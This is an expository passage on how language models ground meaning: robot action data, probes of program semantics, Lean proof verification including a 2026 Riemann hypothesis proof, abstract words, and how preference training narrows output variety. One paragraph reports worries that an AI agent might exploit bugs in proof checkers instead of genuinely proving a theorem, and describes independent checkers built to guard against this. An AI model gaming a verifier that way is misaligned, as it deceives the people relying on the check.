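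Adapting an existing model to a new body takes much less data than training one. Parada reports that the smaller Gemini model, which runs on the robot itself, can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That figure is for controlling new arms, not for learning new words. Ai and colleagues supplemented their data with videos of people doing tasks, and Physical Intelligence has found that models start to transfer what they learn from such videos to robots when pretraining covers enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. *LA4VLA* (2026) cuts existing demonstrations into short pieces, each with its own instruction, and first trains a model on only the words and movements. Without images, the model can predict the movement only from the instruction and the movements themselves.

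There is more evidence that action training can damage a model's use of language than that it improves it. When tested in French, GLAM did worse than choosing commands at random, even though its base model, Flan-T5, had learned from text in several languages. SayCan left its language model unchanged, and its plans were almost as good when requests were in French, Spanish or Chinese as when they were in English. The two systems used different models and were tested on different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. The regrouping of π0.5's vectors by scene also suggests that action training can do damage.

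Developers try to protect what the model learned earlier. In π0.7, the action expert can use everything in the vision-language model, but errors from the action expert do not change that model's parameters. The vision-language model instead learns about movement by predicting action tokens, and it continues to train on text and on questions about pictures. This setup may protect its language ability, but it also limits how directly the action expert's errors can shape the states that represent words.

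Whether action data will teach a model what verbs mean is largely untested. Training a model to reproduce movements accurately doesn't guarantee that it keeps whatever connects those movements to words, though *Lost in Reconstruction* notes that developers usually assume it does. A model can copy a wiping movement perfectly without representing it as the same kind of action as wiping a different surface.

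Customers are also starting to fine-tune models themselves. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered a trial service that lets them adapt its models with their own robot data. If a customer's demonstrations show only one task in each room, the model may stop following instructions, as the models in the swap tests did under the same conditions. Recording several tasks in every scene would reduce this risk, and the customer could check whether it worked by asking the robot for a different object afterwards.

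## Grounding words for abstract things

A robot can test its grasp of "pull" by pulling a drawer and checking whether it opens. It can't test "prime number", "debt" or "justice" this way, and no camera can show it what they refer to. Two of the standards of reference are also hard to apply to such words. Causal history requires a word's use to trace back to its referent, and Baggio and Murphy found it unclear what "democracy" would trace back to. Information plus selection is hard to apply to numbers, because the number 17 doesn't cause anything the way fire causes smoke.

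People still catch each other's mistakes with abstract words, so something must limit how they use them. One can sort the words by what that is:

| Anchor | Examples | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | "sort", "loop", the commands of a programming language | Someone runs the program and it does something else |
| Proof | "prime number", "continuous function" | Someone proves the opposite or finds a counterexample |
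| Measurement | "temperature", "inflation" | An instrument or an index gives a different figure |
| Shared practice | "promise", "right", "money" | Other people object and can say why |

Many words need more than one anchor. A debt exists because people recognise it, but arithmetic settles how much is left after a payment.

### Programs

A program's meaning is unusually easy to establish because a computer can run the program and record what each command changes. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used this to test whether a model trained only to predict tokens learns to represent what programs do. The programs controlled Karel, a simulated robot on an 8-by-8 grid, with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

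The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program came after five starting grids and the five grids it turned them into. The text did not include the intermediate grids. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that produced the right results 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard then ran each program command by command as the model wrote it, and trained probes on the model's vectors to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the largest nonlinear one. In the second half of training, this score rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

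But the vectors might hold only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned what the commands do from the right answers it was trained on. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the vectors but changed what the commands meant. One version swapped left and right. Another reassigned every command, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the vectors held only a list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

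| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, so the vectors fit the commands' real effects better than the reassigned ones. It is harder to say how much better, because four of the five reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two of the originals, and this alone may have made its state harder to predict. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and it lowered the larger probe's score by only 1.7 points. However, we would expect a small drop even if the model does represent the robot's real position, because a probe can often work out the mirrored path from the real one. The control shows that the 82% is not due to the probe alone, but it cannot show how much is due to the probe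 and how much to the model.

Jin and Rinard also did not edit the vectors to see whether the program changed, though Li and colleagues had done a similar test with Othello. Jin and Rinard's only evidence that the model uses the information is that the two scores rose together.

The result still counts against one of Bender and Koller's claims about text. As Jin and Rinard point out, Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. The pairs of grids are in effect tests, and nobody had labelled them as tests for the Karel model.

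Something similar may happen with real software. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded the internal vectors of two models during 22,714 attempts to fix or extend real programs. A linear probe on these vectors predicted whether the current code would pass its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. At 0.83, the probe ranks a randomly chosen passing version above a randomly chosen failing one 83% of the time. With shuffled labels the figure was 50%. Probes could also predict, better than chance, the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps before the model made them.

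These agents run tests as they work, though, and the results become part of the model's input. A probe might partly be detecting a recent "2 failed" message, and predictions many steps ahead might partly reflect which tasks look easy. The finding suggests that the models track whether code works, but it doesn't show that they do so by following what the code does.

*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models exploit regularities in code and so only appear to track a program's state, and that the appearance breaks down when code departs from familiar patterns. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models short programs with a full set of formal rules for running them, then asking for the final values of the variables. In one version of the rules, "+" meant subtract and "−" meant add. In another, symbols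 from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual ones.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The unfamiliar symbols did much less harm than the swapped ones, so most of these models could follow new rules and failed mainly when the rules conflicted with a symbol's usual meaning. That is a weakness in following instructions, but it hardly shows that "+" means nothing to a model. If anything, the model relies too heavily on the usual meaning. The sceptics' prediction fits the results for long programs better. On large machine-generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual rules and 39% with the swapped ones. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them had already overcome the problem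 on short programs.

Execution suits the information-plus-selection standard well, because developers can reward a model for code that passes its tests, whatever any rater believes about it.

### What a proof checker settles

A program can confirm that 17 is prime, but showing that there are infinitely many primes requires a proof, because no program can finish counting them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

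The kernel settles whether a formal statement follows from the axioms. It does not settle whether the statement says what mathematicians meant. Take the theorem that a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set K (on the number line, a set that is bounded and includes its boundary points) reaches a maximum. A faithful translation is

∃ y ∈ K, ∀ x ∈ K: f(x) ≤ f(y),

which means that some single y does at least as well as every x. Someone might put the two parts in the wrong order:

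∀ x ∈ K, ∃ y ∈ K: f(x) ≤ f(y).

This means only that for each x, some y does at least as well. One can always choose y = x, so the proof takes one line and Lean accepts it. The statement holds even where the theorem fails. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, since there is always another number closer to 1, but y = x still satisfies the second formula. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses a mistranslation of this theorem that taking x = y makes true, and warns that such errors are the most likely to survive because they remain provable.

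A mistranslation is less dangerous when the resulting statement is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, includes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. With zero allowed, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but its kernel will reject any attempted proof.

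### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important recent test of these distinctions came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of primes. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, sets out four checks.

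The first was whether the formal statement is right. The full statement is that for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The first exception removes the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The second is there because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to return something everywhere. If ζ returned 0 there, a version without this exception would be false for a reason unrelated to primes.

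Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it, so people had written it down well before there was a proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make it easier to prove.

The second check was whether the code compiles, and dozens of people confirmed that it does. The third was whether it proves that statement and not a similar one, since a library this large could contain its own altered definitions. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

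The fourth check was whether the proof is valid. A Lean file can add its own assumptions and then prove almost anything, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere.

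Lean's users wanted several checkers because AI systems had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) recalls worries that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although he had not seen an agent try this unprompted. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts nothing false. de Moura (2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*) explains that this proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that con-leche could still go wrong if the compiler that built it has a bug. A second version, written in another programming language, Rust, guards against this because the two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

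Later checks agreed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and also checked a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines with identical theorem statements, which six kernels accepted. Mathematicians could be certain that the theorem was true before they understood why, because explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving them.

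The translation was relatively easy to check here because the statement is one sentence and Mathlib already had the definitions. Xena's post describes harder cases. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and by mid-November nobody was known to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made such a specific claim false. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the main theorem.

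Automatic methods have limits. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) reports that comparing a translation with a reference version can reject correct statements because they are formulated differently. It also reports that mathematicians who know Lean judge reliably but cannot keep up with the volume. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses programs to search for counterexamples and for statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met, but finding many defects still requires understanding the mathematics.

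### Whether proof gives "prime" a referent

Lean is the kind of symbol system Harnad had in mind in 1990, and it would check a proof about primes in the same way if "prime" were replaced with "zebra". But unlike the circular definitions in the Chinese dictionary, Lean's definitions all lead back to a few basic notions and axioms. That may be nearly all the grounding anyone can have for mathematical words. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and". One could argue for the same exception for "prime", since no one has ever sensed a prime number, although people do learn small numbers by counting things.

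Information plus selection can also be adapted to mathematics. The number 17 does not cause a model's states, but a state can be active for numerals that stand for primes and inactive for the rest. If developers reward proofs that a checker accepts, training can preserve such a state because it tracks what follows from the axioms. This selects for success with formal statements. To use "prime" correctly in ordinary mathematical English, the model must also translate faithfully between English and the formal language, and the checker does not correct errors in that translation.

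### Temperature and inflation

Instruments ground words for quantities such as temperature. Nobody can feel that a room is at 21.4 degrees, but a mercury thermometer and an electrical one give nearly the same reading. Because they work in different ways, their agreement is good reason to think they respond to the same thing. Developers could connect a language model to thermometers and train it to predict their readings. Training would then penalize a wrong prediction even if every human rater agreed with it.

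The word "inflation" is less straightforward to ground because its referent depends partly on an agreed method of calculation. Suppose that rents rise by 6% in a year and food prices by 2%. An index that gives each half the weight rises by 4%, while one that gives rent a quarter of the weight rises by 3%. Both calculations are correct. Statisticians choose the weights by studying what households buy. A model that tracked every price perfectly would still have to learn which index people meant by "inflation".

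### Promises, rights and justice

Agreement matters even more for promises. If Ann tells Ben that she will repay him on Friday, she has promised because both of them, and the people around them, treat her words as binding. Unlike beeches, which would exist even if nobody had a word for them, promises would not exist without the practice of making them and holding people to them.

On one influential view, a community fixes the reference of words for abstract things by correcting its members. If it rains after a forecast of sunshine, a child may complain that the forecaster promised sun. Adults explain that a forecast is not a promise, and the child gradually learns to use the word as they do. Without such correction, there would be no difference between using "promise" rightly and using it in whatever way seemed right. This argument owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Floridi and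 colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They trace the models' apparent competence partly to the normative practices of the people who wrote the training text.

To take part in this, a model would have to change how it uses a word when people correct it, and keep using it the new way. A chatbot can adopt a correction within a conversation, such as that a forecast is not a promise, but the next conversation starts from the old usage unless its developers store the correction or train on it. The model would also have to resist bad corrections and give reasons, because a speaker who gives in to every objection does nothing to keep the word's meaning stable.

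To make promises, a model would need a lasting record of its commitments, and people would need some way to hold it to them. At present, if an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, the customer will pursue the airline for it. Referring to promises requires neither of these things. A historian can refer to medieval oaths of loyalty without being able to swear one, as long as other historians can correct mistakes about those oaths.

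Preference training already provides some correction, which is easier to trust for social words than for geography. Raters can all be wrong about the Great Wall, but if all competent speakers agree that forecasts are not promises, it is hard to see what fact they could have missed. However, the raters are a small group following a company's instructions, so their agreement is only a sample of the community's.

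This reasoning fails for moral words. A whole society can agree that slavery is just, but most people today would call that society mistaken. Shared practice may determine what people are arguing about when they argue about justice, but not who is right. Some philosophers think that "just" refers to a real property that communities can get wrong, and others think that it mainly expresses an attitude. Training a model to use "just" as the majority does would give it states that track majority opinion, which is neither such a property nor the expression of an attitude.

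### Abstract concepts and bodily experience

Psychologists who study grounded cognition try to ground abstract words in experience. They hold that people represent a concept by partly reactivating the states they were in when they experienced it. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) cites brain imaging in which understanding "kick" activates areas similar to those involved in kicking. Early versions of the theory relied on the senses and movement, so they had obvious difficulty with abstract concepts such as justice and democracy.

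One reply is that people understand abstract things through metaphors that borrow the structure of something concrete. English speakers say that prices rise and fall, for example, as if quantity were height. Another reply is that experience includes more than the five senses. Emotions, bodily feelings and dealings with other people could all contribute to "justice". The concept of truth could include the feeling that what we see matches what we imagined. For example, someone might hear that there is a cup on the table, imagine it, then look and notice the match.

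Critics of grounded cognition have long argued that concepts have a word-like format that is not tied to any of the senses. Friedrich and colleagues report that most researchers now accept a hybrid of the two positions, in which people use both formats depending on the task. Friedrich and colleagues support the grounded approach, but they think its main theories became too detailed too early. The theories use terms inconsistently, experiments test them unsystematically, and it is hard to say what result would refute them. They also concede that listing the kinds of experience involved does not explain how any of them comes to represent a concept.

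Two judges may have different feelings about punishment and still refer to the same right of appeal, so their feelings cannot be what makes the phrase refer to it. Metaphors are also too unspecific to determine what a word refers to. Thinking of justice as a balance does not determine which criminal sentences are just, and people apply the same image to diets and budgets. Grounded cognition is more convincing as an account of how people store and use abstract concepts than of what abstract words refer to.

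Friedrich and colleagues treat language models as the clearest example of ungrounded symbols, because a model connects "red" only to other words, such as "apple", "wine" and "communist". If they are right, models should do worst on the parts of abstract concepts that come from feeling. The results from Chlapanis and colleagues support this only in part. Models seldom mentioned such feelings unprompted for nouns like "justice", but when asked for ratings, the best models came close to human ones.

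## How filtering ideas by human preference works and where it fails

A language model that can use words like "inflation" and "prime number" can also combine them into suggestions nobody has made before. Most new combinations are bad, so producing good ideas means generating candidates and then selecting the good ones. The "babble and prune" entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes this process and warns against judging ideas too early, judging them too harshly, or never examining them critically.

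Much of the filtering of ideas depends on human preference. Reviewers decide which research proposals get time and money. A developer can have a model write twenty candidates and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. In preference training, people's choices change the language model itself, so they also affect which ideas it generates. People rarely get to judge an idea that training has made the model unlikely to produce.

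### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers ask raters to compare responses partly because comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For example, someone who can't write a good joke can still choose the better of two.

The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

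P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Only the difference between the rewards matters. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters prefer A 73% of the time. The reward model learns r from many such comparisons. Its penalty for each is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if it scored the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower.

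Developers then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a response and p(y) the adjusted model's. Training tries to maximise

(average of r(y) under p) − β KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)].

The KL term measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

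p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the quantity to be maximised as β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*). A KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at p = p\*.

Direct preference optimization solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln [p\*(y) / p₀(y)] + β ln Z. The Z term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model.

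Because the reward appears in an exponent, a small difference in popularity can become a large difference in probability. Suppose two ideas start out equally probable and 55% of raters prefer the first. The gap in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, the first idea's share rises to 88%, and with β = 0.05 it rises to 98%. The 45% of raters who preferred the other idea have almost no influence on what the model produces.

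Rafailov and colleagues say the KL term protects against this kind of narrowing, which researchers call mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reply in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when β is small, the best solution is itself concentrated on very few outputs. A better training algorithm would only reach that collapsed solution more reliably. Both descriptions are consistent with the formula, because a large β preserves variety but reduces the effect of raters' preferences.

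### A taste for the familiar

If raters find two ideas equally good, the formula leaves their relative probabilities as they were. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters are not that neutral, because people tend to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

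r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y) + ε.

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that doesn't depend on the response. The starting model's probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since a pretrained model gives high probabilities to the sort of text people often write. Putting this reward into the formula for p\* turns the bias into an extra factor of p₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is

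p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful ideas, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Any positive bias raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which favours whatever was already most probable. If α equals β, the power is 2, so three equally useful ideas with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up with probabilities proportional to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. If developers then halve β, the power rises to 3.

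| Idea | Starting model | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Less familiar | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Least familiar | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

By the same equation, raters will score the least familiar idea as highly as the familiar one only if its true usefulness is greater by α ln(0.50/0.20), or 0.92α. For an idea a thousand times less probable than its rival, the required difference is 6.9α, so a filter with this bias penalizes the most original ideas most.

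To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 ± 0.07 when the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 when GLM 4.5 does.

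The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if clearer writing is also more typical, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimate of 0.57 also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the pretrained model, but developers normally start from a fine-tuned one. The bias then still pulls towards typical text, but the result is no longer an exact power of the starting probabilities.

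### Where the variety goes

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 simple requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, whereas only 31% of American students in an older survey named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with survey data, although the comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could. Asking for originality mostly led the models to a different common answer. When Parikh asked 44 of them for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian". Someone who asks three different chatbots for ideas may therefore get little more variety than from one.

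Preference training is not the only cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For prompts from 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers each and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity:

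| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that had preference training, most of the loss of variety came before it. The Think model was fine-tuned on reasoning written by just two other models, while the Instruct model's data came from more varied sources. Instruct had more variety left than Think for preference training to remove. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters as much as the method.

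Parikh found the same pattern in a larger Olmo model. Its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time after pretraining, 54% after fine-tuning and 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase comes from the model learning to answer questions. But the pretrained model already tended to rank the common answer above the alternatives, so fine-tuning seems to strengthen that existing tendency.

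In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning alone can make a model's output collapse into less variety, and that variety fell further as the model fitted the fine-tuning examples more closely. On a story-writing test, larger pretrained models were more varied than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models were mostly less varied.

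Experiments have produced different results. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization reduced it. After training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions on a test of truthfulness, all the answers meant the same thing. If the data matter as much as Karouzos and colleagues think, the results don't contradict each other, because the damage at each stage depends on that stage's examples and on how much variety earlier stages have left.

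Human taste is also hard to separate from the other causes. Olmo's preference data included judgments by a GPT model, so the losses at that stage don't isolate the effect of human raters. Much of its fine-tuning data also came from chatbots such as GPT-4 that had already been through preference training, so some of their raters' tastes may have entered Olmo through that text.

A model can become less varied simply by giving fewer wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On simple programming problems, only 38% remained. For stories, the 16 attempts at each prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories before this training and 2.6 after it, yet the later versions of the model won more than 97% of comparisons with the pretrained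 model. The judge was another language model, which may favor the kinds of stories those versions write. Even so, this training plausibly helps a reader who wants one good story but hurts a writer who wants sixteen starting points.

### Getting variety back

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers match. For the three ideas above, that chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 at the start and about 0.50 at power 2, which is 1.3 times as high. The paper compares four small models with people's answers to three large surveys. At first, the chance of a match for three of the models was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as for people. After fine-tuning on enough of the survey answers, the ratio was close to 1 for all four.

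Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but this remedy trains a model to imitate a population. More preference data would not have the same effect, because a reward model that learned raters' tastes perfectly would also learn their bias. Imitation also has limits. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that training on human-written teaching material generally did little to widen the range of teaching approaches. Fine-tuning on essay feedback was the exception, but the model then used questions more often than people did (in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of human ones), and its vocabulary became more repetitive.

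Other remedies change what training rewards or preserves. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for outputs that are good but improbable. In the three-idea example with unbiased raters, adding β ln(0.50/0.20) to the least familiar idea's reward multiplies its relative probability by 2.5, making it as likely as the favourite. This works only if the idea is already known to be good.

Springer and colleagues instead label pretraining documents with features such as topic and type of action. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to respond given the labels, but doesn't change how it chooses them. When the model writes a story, it first picks labels from the wide range it learned in pretraining. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between fine-tuned and pretrained models.

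Users can also recover variety from a finished model. Zhang and colleagues ask for several responses at once with the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The probabilities may add little, because according to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method does about as well as asking for all the answers without them, and sometimes worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 87% of the possibilities when asked for probabilities and 93% when not.

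Luo, King and colleagues describe a more disruptive method in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*. They put a random noun before the prompt and force each new sentence to begin with a few random letters. With "Food" and "Pas", for example, a request for a history topic can produce "Pasta and the silk road". They asked GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields. Ordinary prompting produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Their method produced 1,307 from around the world, and 98% of the responses were relevant.

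GPT-5.1 could evidently produce many battlefields that it almost never offered. But a method like this only improves how ideas are generated. Someone who started with 19 suggestions now has 1,307 to judge, so the quality of the filtering matters more.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

The earlier defence of preference training was that a rater can approve of "Paris is in France" because she has been there or checked a map. She can't check whether an untried idea will work that way, so she has to rely on her experience with similar ideas and on how promising this one sounds.

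Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how far such judgments can be trusted. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers scored research ideas about language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones.

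Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without learning where it came from. Researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and submitted their code with a short paper of at least four pages. A group of 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10:

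| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. For effectiveness, they fell 1.83 points more (p = 0.003).

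The AI ideas ended up scoring below the human ones, but the difference is not significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). It is significant on most measures when every review counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general, so the more cautious approach of counting each idea once seems right. The experiment shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse.

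Human preference was also a poor predictor of which individual ideas would do well. Scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, and for AI ideas the correlation between excitement scores was moderately negative. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on 24 ideas, but it does not support trying the most exciting proposals first.

One possible explanation is that preference training had already selected for text that sounds promising, so the AI proposals seemed better than they were. Si and colleagues did not test this. Unequal effort is a less likely explanation. Researchers spent more time on human ideas, 113 hours versus 94, but reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and equally well coded.

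The scores after execution were still human judgments, but reviewers could now respond to experimental results, so their scores could depend on whether the method worked as well as on how it sounded. The comparison is therefore between human preferences formed with and without evidence from the world.

### How newer models' ideas compare

Two comparisons from 2026 use later models and many more ideas, though neither carries out the ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified a handful of earlier works that probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted every idea by why the research was needed and how it would proceed.

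A need to connect separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 22% to 39% of the models' ideas. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over the seven kinds of motivation, the human papers scored 0.93 and the models scored between 0.55 and 0.76. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest spread among the models.

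This narrowness would be hard to notice when reading one idea at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for identifying a precise bottleneck and for avoiding boilerplate. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with a single proposal, and would notice only after reading fifty that most of them propose to connect two things.

The size of the difference is less certain. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers they received, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction and knew far more than a handful of abstracts. Only the human ideas had been filtered, by peer review.

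In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by letting agents search a large collection of papers published up to the end of 2025. The agents, built on six models, wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these with papers that researchers in the same four areas of computer science published in 2026, and also measured how closely those papers matched each other. The proposals matched the 2026 papers about 26% as well as the papers matched each other in the literature they cited, and 18% as well in their ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom took the same concrete approach.

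Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, to test whether proposals that resemble no human paper were opportunities everyone had missed. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. The proposals without a human counterpart did worst.

Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unusual proposals were weaker, not just different. They are probably right, but expert review cannot settle the question. Reviewers who favour familiar ideas would mark down a good one because it is unfamiliar, and Si and colleagues found that experts are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. The models also included small, inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. Finding out would require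 testing the unusual proposals, which is becoming more practical as AI systems learn to run experiments themselves.

### What preference is good for

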